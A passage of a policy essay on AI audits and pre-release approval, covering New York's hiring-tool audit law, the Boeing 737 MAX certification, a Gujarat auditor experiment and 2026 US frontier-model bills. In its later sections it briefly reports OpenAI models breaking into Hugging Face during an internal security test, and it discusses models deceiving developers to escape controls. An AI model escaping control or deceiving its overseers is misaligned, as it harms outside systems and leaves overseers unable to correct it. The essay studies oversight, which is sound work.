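The rules also don't specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). DCWP has no list of approved auditors. An auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop the tool. But the company that wants the audit chooses and pays the auditor. One auditor in the sample stated whether each tool had "passed", and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

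### Few audits and little enforcement

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, less than 5%, and notices from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because each employer decides whether its tool is covered. Under DCWP's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer that gives the tool's score a weight of 30%, and a recruiter's reading of the CV and an interview 35% each, needs no audit. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Jacob Metcalf, one of the researchers, told a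 newspaper that employers have "almost unlimited discretion" over whether the law applies to them, according to NYSSCPA, New York's society of accountants.

This discretion also makes the published results less informative, because an employer with a bad result has good reason to decide that its tool is outside the law and publish nothing. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8.

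In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review included interviews, a study of DCWP's procedures and test calls to 311, the city's complaint line. About 75% of the test calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one operator told the caller to complain to the employer. DCWP had received very few real complaints and had not tried to find out why.

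The Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies with published audits. DCWP had found one problem among them, while the staff found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the publication of results. DCWP had mostly not used its own investigation procedures or asked the city's technology office for help. Mayuga, then DCWP's commissioner, had told the city council six months earlier that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law.

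DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including those to handle complaints better and review audits more thoroughly. But according to Timko and Schmidt, whose company sells such audits, DCWP declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look systematically for violations nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals matter more than the promises because applicants rarely know that a tool has rejected them, so they have little reason to complain.

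WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a larger budget, more staff and a research division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. In October 2026, the city council held a hearing on AI with technology companies and whistleblowers. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes Levine's strategy as enforcing existing laws and strengthening the city's ability to challenge technology companies. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees. It is unclear whether DCWP now checks employers that have published nothing.

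Connecticut drew on New York's law for its own rules on hiring tools, which take effect in October 2027, but left out the compulsory audit. Employers there will have to tell applicants about the tool and the data it uses, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Courts may consider whether an employer tested for bias, so employers still have some incentive to test.

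### How Boeing staff certified the 737 MAX

Local Law 144 may have failed only because its standard was vague and its regulator weak. The 737 MAX shows that a gate can also fail despite detailed standards, an experienced regulator and years of testing. The software at fault followed fixed rules written by engineers, so it was not AI. But it was an automated system that could act against its users' wishes, and its developer did much of the assessment.

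The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can use it, but it delegates much of this work to the manufacturers. About 1,500 Boeing employees could check parts of a design against the FAA's rules and approve them on the FAA's behalf. Boeing paid these employees and, since 2009, had also selected them under FAA supervision. The FAA office that oversaw them had just over 40 staff.

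The FAA divided the certification of the MAX into separate plans and decided for each whether to keep the work or delegate it. According to a 2020 report by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA first delegated 28 of 87 plans. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they sat further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down without a command from the pilots. During certification, Boeing changed this system considerably:

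| | Early design | Design that entered service |
|---|---|---|
| When it could act | In rare high-speed manoeuvres | At low speeds as well |
| What triggered it | A sensor for the angle of the nose to the airflow, plus high g-forces | The angle sensor alone |
| Maximum movement of the tail each time | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

One faulty sensor could now trigger MCAS in normal flight. If the pilots corrected the movement, the system could act again five seconds later. Two uncorrected activations were enough to move the tail close to its limit.

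### What the FAA knew about MCAS

In September 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that Boeing staff had discussed in 2013 how to present MCAS to outsiders. The staff warned in their minutes that calling it a new function might mean more certification work and more pilot training, so they proposed to describe it as part of an existing system. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid extra training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions to switch to the MAX.

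The committee also found that in 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within a few seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

In March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed believed that the system worked only in rare high-speed conditions, but Boeing was then expanding it. According to the inspector general, some FAA flight test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the people who decided on pilot training did not, and Boeing did not submit certification documents that described it.

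The safety assessment therefore covered a weaker system than the one airlines received. An AI developer can create the same gap by retraining a model between testing and launch. Tuan and Sanyal's proposed certificate for AI agents, which lapses whenever the code or model changes, would prevent this if someone enforced it.

In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty angle sensor made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots did not know the system existed, because Boeing had not put it in their manual. In December, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world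 grounded the model. The US ban lasted 20 months. The corrected software compares two sensors and acts only once for each event.

### What the inquiries found and Congress changed

In October 2019, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The House committee blamed faulty technical assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and very weak FAA oversight. It also cited a 2016 survey in which 39% of the responding Boeing staff who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. In a January 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion and admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud.

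The House committee noted that the MAX had complied with the FAA's rules and was still unsafe. Better delegates might therefore not have been enough, because part of the problem was the assumptions about pilots in the rules.

A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's certification system, including delegation, was effective and had helped make flying very safe. Its argument has some force, since airliners certified under similar arrangements had an excellent record. But that record depended on the FAA finding out about the riskiest parts of a design, which it did not do with the 737 MAX.

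Congress kept delegation but changed it in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can change the aircraft's path without the pilots' command. The FAA must approve the individual engineers who act for it, and managers are prohibited from interfering with them. Before the FAA delegates decisions on critical design features, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react.

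The manufacturer still pays these engineers. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing's reorganised system still left room for retaliation against them. FAA approval may make it harder for Boeing to appoint someone unsuitable, but it doesn't remove the worry that a critical finding could harm an engineer's career.

### A field experiment on who pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers much better evidence of how payment affects assessors than either failure does. Industrial plants there that may pollute heavily must submit a yearly audit. Each plant chooses and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator.

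The rules for auditors were strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify them for false reports. But plants and auditors said that a plant could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while taking the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors cannot have taken all of them.

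Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of these for the new system and left the others in the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
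- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly;
- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice;
- in the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the auditor's reading *a* for each pollutant with the repeated reading *b* and divided the difference by *s*, the standard deviation of the repeated readings:

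Δ = (*a* − *b*) / *s*.

They averaged this over six water pollutants and three air pollutants, giving water and air equal weight. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average payment at 45,000.

Under the old system, 29% of the readings were falsely reported as below the legal limit. Many were just below it, probably because much lower readings would have looked suspicious. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% did. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

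Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the researchers had assigned them to a plant than when a plant had hired them. The difference therefore did not arise simply because the new system attracted more honest auditors.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. These penalties included closing a plant or having its electricity cut off.

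This is strong evidence that how an auditor is hired and paid can bias the result, at least where nobody checks the work. It is weaker evidence about which remedy to choose, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package. They argue that each change supports the others, since higher pay alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to seem lenient if plants still chose whom to hire. They also have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year.

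Pollution is also easier to check than most properties of an AI system, because two competent engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. Competent assessors can disagree about whether a model's remaining risks are acceptable. The method would transfer best to figures that a second assessor can reproduce, such as an impact ratio, if the employer preserves the data and the version of the tool.

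### Which remedies AI rules have adopted

AI rules have so far adopted only parts of the Gujarat package:

| Remedy in Gujarat | Nearest equivalent in AI rules |
|---|---|
| An outsider assigns the auditor | In the EU, the Commission arranges the notified body for systems that its AI Office supervises |
| A central fund pays the auditor | In China, the internet regulator reportedly hires agencies to test chatbots |
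| Independent engineers repeat some measurements | Chinese officials test a new chatbot after the company's own assessment |
| Accurate auditors earn more | None in the regimes described so far |

In the EU, the provider still pays for the assessment. New York has adopted none of these remedies, although the Comptroller's review of 32 companies was in effect a one-off check of DCWP's work.

Lawmakers more often rely on rules about the auditor's independence. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, bans fees that depend on the result, and does not let the same auditor continue for more than ten years. Such rules are worth having, but Gujarat's old system still produced false reports even though its auditors had to change plants regularly. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register of audits in New York, with standard formats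 and no deletion of old reports. That would make it easier for outsiders to check the auditors' work, but employers would still hire the auditors.

### The case for delegation

Governments delegate assessments mainly because they lack the staff and expertise to do them. In March 2019, the FAA's acting head told Congress that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than most officials could, and an agency that tried to do their assessments itself would have to compete for the same people. The shortage is probably worse in AI, including for auditors of frontier model developers, because few people outside the companies know how to test the systems.

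New York had the same reason to delegate, since DCWP could not have tested hundreds of hiring tools itself. But DCWP neither chose the auditors nor properly checked their work, so it relied on private expertise with little control over how employers used it.

The Gujarat experiment suggests a middle way, in which the regulator leaves audits to private auditors but changes who hires and pays them and checks a sample of their measurements. These changes made the auditors much more honest. Checking a fifth of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues found would have meant about 23 checks in 16 months, fewer than the Comptroller's staff made in their single review. DCWP would need technical help to do this well, and the city's technology office was available. But these checks would only improve the audits that employers publish. To reach employers that publish nothing, the city would also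 have to stop letting employers decide whether the law applies to them.

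## Frontier models: disclosure laws, government testing and the licensing bills of 2026

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability, such as the most advanced models behind ChatGPT and Claude. In the United States and the EU, the laws on these models mostly require developers to disclose their safety plans, test results and accidents. Developers do not need anyone's approval to release a model. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three proposals that would let the government block a release, including one that would require a licence, but none had become law.

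Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue has trained a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its own tests suggest that a moderately skilled criminal could use the model to break into a hospital's network. The company has added safeguards that it thinks are good enough, and it wants to release the model.

### Disclosure in California, New York and Illinois

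Whether a law covers the model usually depends on how much computation went into training it. A common estimate for language models is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and *D* is the number of tokens it was trained on. If the model uses a trillion parameters and the company trained it on 50 trillion tokens, *C* is about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. That is three times the threshold in California's law, 10²⁶ operations.

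California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. By the time they release a frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessment and describes any part outside evaluators played.

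The company can publish this report and release the model at the same time. If the report is false or missing, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not let any official stop the release. After release, the company normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. If people are in imminent danger, it must alert an authority within 24 hours.

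SB 53 does contain something close to a legal condition on launch, because a large developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework. If the framework promises not to release a model with these hacking skills until outside experts have failed to get past its safeguards, the developer must keep that promise. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

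New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred releases posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. California had already had a similar dispute over SB 1047, a stricter bill that its governor vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the states' turn towards transparency partly to that dispute.

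Critics of SB 1047 also objected to its fixed computation threshold, which could cover routine models and miss smaller ones with worrying capabilities. If the company in the example trained a model with 200 billion parameters on the same data, training would take only about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so California's law would not cover the model even if it were just as good at hacking into hospitals.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also requires third-party audits, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. The auditors can examine the evidence, but the developer still decides whether to release the model. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the three similar laws could become a national standard in practice. This is plausible because keeping a separate safety framework for each state would be awkward for a company. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) likewise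 expects that how California applies SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Disclosure rules do stay useful longer than a list of required tests. However, they rely on customers, journalists and legislators to react, and those people may not do so before the first harm occurs, such as a hospital losing its records.

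### The EU's duties for models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which do not go through the conformity assessment for high-risk systems. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model in the example and its smaller version both exceed this threshold.

The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Article 55 requires the company to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

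The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how a company can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories must define in advance which levels of risk they would accept, and may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must also write a model report that gives their test results, describes their safeguards and justifies the release. They should send this report to the AI Office by launch day, but may send it up to 15 business days later if they are acting in good faith and send an interim version first.

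The AI Office does not approve the model report, so the company can launch without waiting for a reply. Since August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating a model itself and requiring the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the company in the example, the maximum is about $60 million.

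A recall works only if the company still controls the model. The company can switch the model off in minutes if customers use it through the company's servers. But once the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone may have a copy, and a recall has little practical effect. The case for checking before release is therefore much stronger for open-weight models, but the EU's rules do not require approval for them either.

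| Regime | Main duties | Can an authority stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Safety framework, transparency report, incident reports | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same | No |
| Illinois | Much the same, plus outside audits | No |
| EU | Risk assessment, incident reports and, under the code, a model report | Approval is not required, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
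| US federal review | None, because participation is voluntary | Not under the executive order |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though international meetings have moved away from safety and towards investment.

### Federal reviews, export licences and auditors

The Trump administration began 2026 opposed to new federal regulation of AI. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes that, less than three months before the June draft bill, the White House was telling Congress not to set up a new rulemaking body. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the administration's change of position to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented hacking abilities.

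On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers may submit a model for a 30-day review, as two members of Congress explain in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

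If the company in the example takes part, federal testers might find a way around its safeguards that its own staff missed. That would help the company, which presumably does not want to be responsible for attacks on hospitals. But if the company and the testers disagree about how serious the problem is, the order leaves the decision to the company.

The government can also use export law to control AI models. The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before it supplies a particular technology to foreigners. Anthropic reportedly received a letter about export licences in June 2026. A licence requirement could seriously delay a launch for a company with customers around the world. But it is meant to control which foreigners get the technology, and a model that is safe to export can still be dangerous to hospitals at home, or the reverse.

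*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports the newest measure, a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire outside auditors, set by a White House body called the SI Force. Unless the terms of the audit prevented it, a company could meet the deadline and release a model the next day, before the auditor had tested anything or consented to the release.

### Is approval already required in practice?

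The evidence supports the claim that the government has a great deal of informal influence over releases, but not the stronger claim that the company in the example already needs federal approval. The stronger claim would follow if Hashim and colleagues are right that a licensing law would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

The executive order is voluntary. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that the labs' commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Senator Adam Schiff, who later wrote the licensing bill, seems to have held a similar view. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, he argued that only legislation could make independent monitors compulsory for every company (Schiff, 2026). Both statements predate the White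 House deadline for hiring auditors, so they do not rule out a later change.

If the company released its model without waiting, it would break the law under a licensing regime. Under the executive order, it might lose the government's goodwill, some federal contracts or favourable treatment of its next export licence application. A large developer may well wait to avoid those losses, and for that developer the review works much like an approval, but a rival with no federal business might not wait.

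China's regulator could turn a filing into something like a licence by refusing to accept it, but only because the law already required the filing. Informal pressure has no such requirement behind it, and it is also less predictable for developers than a statute would be. The company has no published standard to meet, no deadline by which the government must answer and no formal decision to challenge in court.

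### The forerunners of the three bills

The idea of compulsory federal testing predates the executive order. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) proposed that the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before their developers could sell them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that they were still pressing for a vote in September 2026.

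Other bills focus on stopping models that are already running. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to build the technical means to do so. Senator John Kennedy planned a similar bill, while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. None of the Senate bills had a timetable for a vote, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

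One of the current proposals descends directly from the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on 4 June. It would have required the largest developers to use licensed private assessors, called independent verification organisations, to monitor risks continuously and report at least twice a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing centre. If an assessor found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

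The GW Regulatory Studies Center contrasts this compulsory outside assessment with the EU's reliance on the manufacturer's own declaration. The contrast is accurate for most high-risk systems in the EU, such as the CV-ranking tool, but less so for frontier models. Those come under separate EU rules, and the code of practice generally expects outside evaluators to test the riskiest ones.

The draft also defined catastrophic risk more broadly than the state laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws require the deaths, injuries or damage to come from a single incident, but the draft did not. If the company's model attacked 200 hospitals over several months and caused $10 million of damage at each, the total would be $2 billion, well above the $1 billion threshold in California's law. But the company could argue that the state's definition did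 not apply, because no single attack came close to the threshold.

In exchange, the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought this clause would make it do more harm than good. Obernolte and Trahan responded to such criticism on 23 July by introducing the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower override. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a three-tier system in which larger developers have more duties.

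The July bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive incident reports and license the assessors. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the official would have 180 days to write rules for the assessors and minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Unlike the June draft, the July bill counts a model deceiving its developer to escape controls as a critical safety incident, if the deception happens outside a designed test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

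Under the July bill, penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The IAPP notes that the state laws cap them at between $1 million and $3 million. If the company in the example failed to report a single incident for 60 days, it could owe up to $60 million under the July bill but no more than $1 million in California. For a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine would equal about four and a half hours of sales.

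### The MONITOR, SAFE AI and revised FRONTIER Acts

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, although the two are still talking. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

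All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | One Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican | One Democrat |
| Who evaluates the model? | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations |
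| Are there binding federal safety standards? | The model needs federal approval | Yes | No |
| Who must act for a release to go ahead or stop? | The regulator must approve it | Evaluators test first, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | The government must step in to block it |
| Do stronger state laws survive? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows a large change since June, when even the most ambitious federal draft would have suspended state laws for three years. Under any of the new proposals, California could later require its own approval before launch.

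### One model under three bills

Under the MONITOR Act, an independent verification organisation would evaluate the company's model, and the company could not release it without approval. Suppose the assessor spends a month trying to get past the safeguards and succeeds in 3 of 200 attempts, but nobody can agree whether a criminal would be as persistent. The company would have to wait, because a licensing law puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer.

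Under the revised FRONTIER Act, a model with the same result might be released. An assessor would examine it, but there would be no binding federal safety standard for it to fail. To stop the release, the government would have to conclude that the model was dangerous and order it blocked. Officials might reasonably decide that they could not defend such an order on the basis of 3 successes in 200 attempts. The company could then release the model and improve the safeguards later.

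The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators work inside the company and test the model before the company used it internally, and again before public release. Developers often use new models for their own programming and research long before customers see them. If this model could break into hospitals, it could also attack outside systems while the company's engineers were using it, so a check just before the public launch would come too late.

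In July, OpenAI models accidentally broke into Hugging Face during an internal security evaluation. Requiring certification before public release would not have prevented this. Requiring it before internal deployment might not have either, because the models escaped during the kind of test that such certification requires. Preventing the accident would have taken rules on how to run the test safely.

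The SAFE AI Act would also require the model to meet government safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could block the release if the model seemed unacceptably dangerous, and the company could face civil penalties for violations. The draft would let CAISI require companies to set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The certification regimes for medical devices, cars and chatbots do not regulate how fast the next product may improve.

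The draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This matters because the company and the hospitals have different interests. Suppose the company expects to earn $40 million by launching a month earlier, and there is a 10% chance that the model will escape its instructions and cause $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is

0.10 × $1 billion = $100 million,

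so society would do better if the company waited. A company that expects to pay little of the damage would launch. If it had to pay all of it, it would prefer to wait, provided it accepted the 10% estimate and could afford the bill. With $2 billion in revenue it might survive a $1 billion claim but not a $20 billion one, which is why liability cannot replace a gate for the largest risks.

The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its start date. The emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the full system would begin in September 2028. A developer that releases three models a year would release four or five before then. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave its regulator 180 days for the main rules, which is faster but leaves little time to hire people and license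 assessors.

### When the regulator does not answer

The effects of a licensing system depend heavily on what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. If the application is approved automatically, the company in the example can wait until the deadline passes, and a busy agency will let through models that nobody has examined. With automatic refusal, an understaffed agency can keep a safe model off the market for months without giving the company any written reasons to dispute.

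According to a comment in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a framework that OpenAI proposed in June has a similar problem, because its testing gate would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with releases. Congress could reduce the problem by allowing the regulator to extend a deadline once, and requiring a signed decision with stated reasons for any such delay.

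The same document questions whether private assessors are needed. The United States has only about five frontier labs, so government testing could be faster and more independent than creating a new industry of assessors. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes independent verifiers, argues that a competitive market of verifiers can adapt faster than fixed rules. The Washington Examiner article makes the related point that the necessary tests still have to be invented. Both sides could be right if private organisations developed the tests and the government decided which results were good enough. The MONITOR Act seems closest to that arrangement, although much would depend on who chooses and pays the assessors.

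### What the developers want

The largest developers generally say they want federal regulation, but their proposals leave them more control than a licence would. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

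Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours after an assessment to report such a risk. The labs could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the draft reflected proposals it had made publicly since June and called them "sensible policies".

These thresholds resemble those in California's law, but California uses them to define the risks that a developer must assess and describe, while Anthropic's draft would use them to limit when the government may act. A high threshold does more harm when it stops officials from blocking a release than when it only shortens a report. If evaluators expected the model in the example to cause ten deaths and $300 million of damage at hospitals, the government could not block it under this draft.

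Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. There is a reasonable case for some fixed threshold, because an unlimited power to block models would let an administration punish a company it disliked. But the draft could have limited that risk with a lower threshold and a quick court appeal. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the criticism, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

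### Safety groups and opponents of licensing

The groups that wrote to the Senate in September said a federal law must at least have the government set binding safety standards, require independent audits, and leave states free to go further. They wanted models examined before both internal and external deployment. Of the three proposals, only the SAFE AI Act clearly meets all these conditions, because the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding standards.

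Some of the same groups had praised the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* quotes Bullock calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Trahan's office chose the quotations, so they are weak evidence of how many people opposed the bill. Even these supporters had reservations. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The later decision to keep stronger state laws removes that concern.

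Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's only Republican sponsor, says developers of the most powerful systems should be able to show "they've done their homework" before the systems are widely used (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). She also wants to leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards, so state powers have some Republican support.

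Opponents worry about cost and speed. Frazier and Thierer argue in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* that costly rules in a few large Democratic states will hold back innovation in the whole country. Their objection applies more to separate state regimes than to a federal licence, and a single licence that replaced state laws would answer much of it. But all three current proposals would add federal duties and let the states keep theirs, so a developer might have to satisfy federal, California and New York regulators in turn.

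Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation supported the July bill because it relied on audits and disclosure and did not "micromanage" development. A licensing requirement would probably lose supporters like him, and a limit on how fast capabilities may grow would be even more likely to do so. AEI's argument for transparency also counts against licensing, since a standard written in 2027 may test for the wrong dangers by 2029. The SAFE AI Act tries to avoid this problem by letting an agency set and change the standards, so Congress would be asking companies to accept rules that have not yet been written.

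The proposals also have little time, because any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will control the next Congress, which should help Schiff and Trahan if they reintroduce theirs, but they would still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

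## Whether a certificate can mean much for a general-purpose model

The FDA clears a stroke tool for a stated use, such as moving urgent scans to the front of a specialist's queue. A general-purpose model can write a letter, suggest a diagnosis or look for flaws in a hospital's software, so it is much harder to say what a certificate for it would cover.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives the main argument for still requiring approval before release. Governments have usually acted after a disaster, as when the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. If an advanced AI system escaped human control, there might be no second chance, so the developer should have to show before release that the model is safe.

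The strength of this argument depends on how bad the first accident would be. A chatbot that invents a legal case does limited harm, and its developer can correct it later. Requiring approval before launch makes much more sense for a model that lets criminals break into hundreds of hospitals at once.

### What made drug approval work

Supporters of licensing often point to the FDA's approval of new drugs. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this "approval regulation", in which the government requires experiments and bases its licensing decision on them. A company can't sell a drug until it has run the trials, so the FDA's power to refuse approval makes companies produce evidence that might not otherwise exist. The trials are informative because the drug is a fixed compound, taken at a stated dose for a stated condition.

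Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier AI fits this model poorly in four respects:

- It is hard to define the product, which could be the trained model, a customised version or an app that gives the model extra tools.
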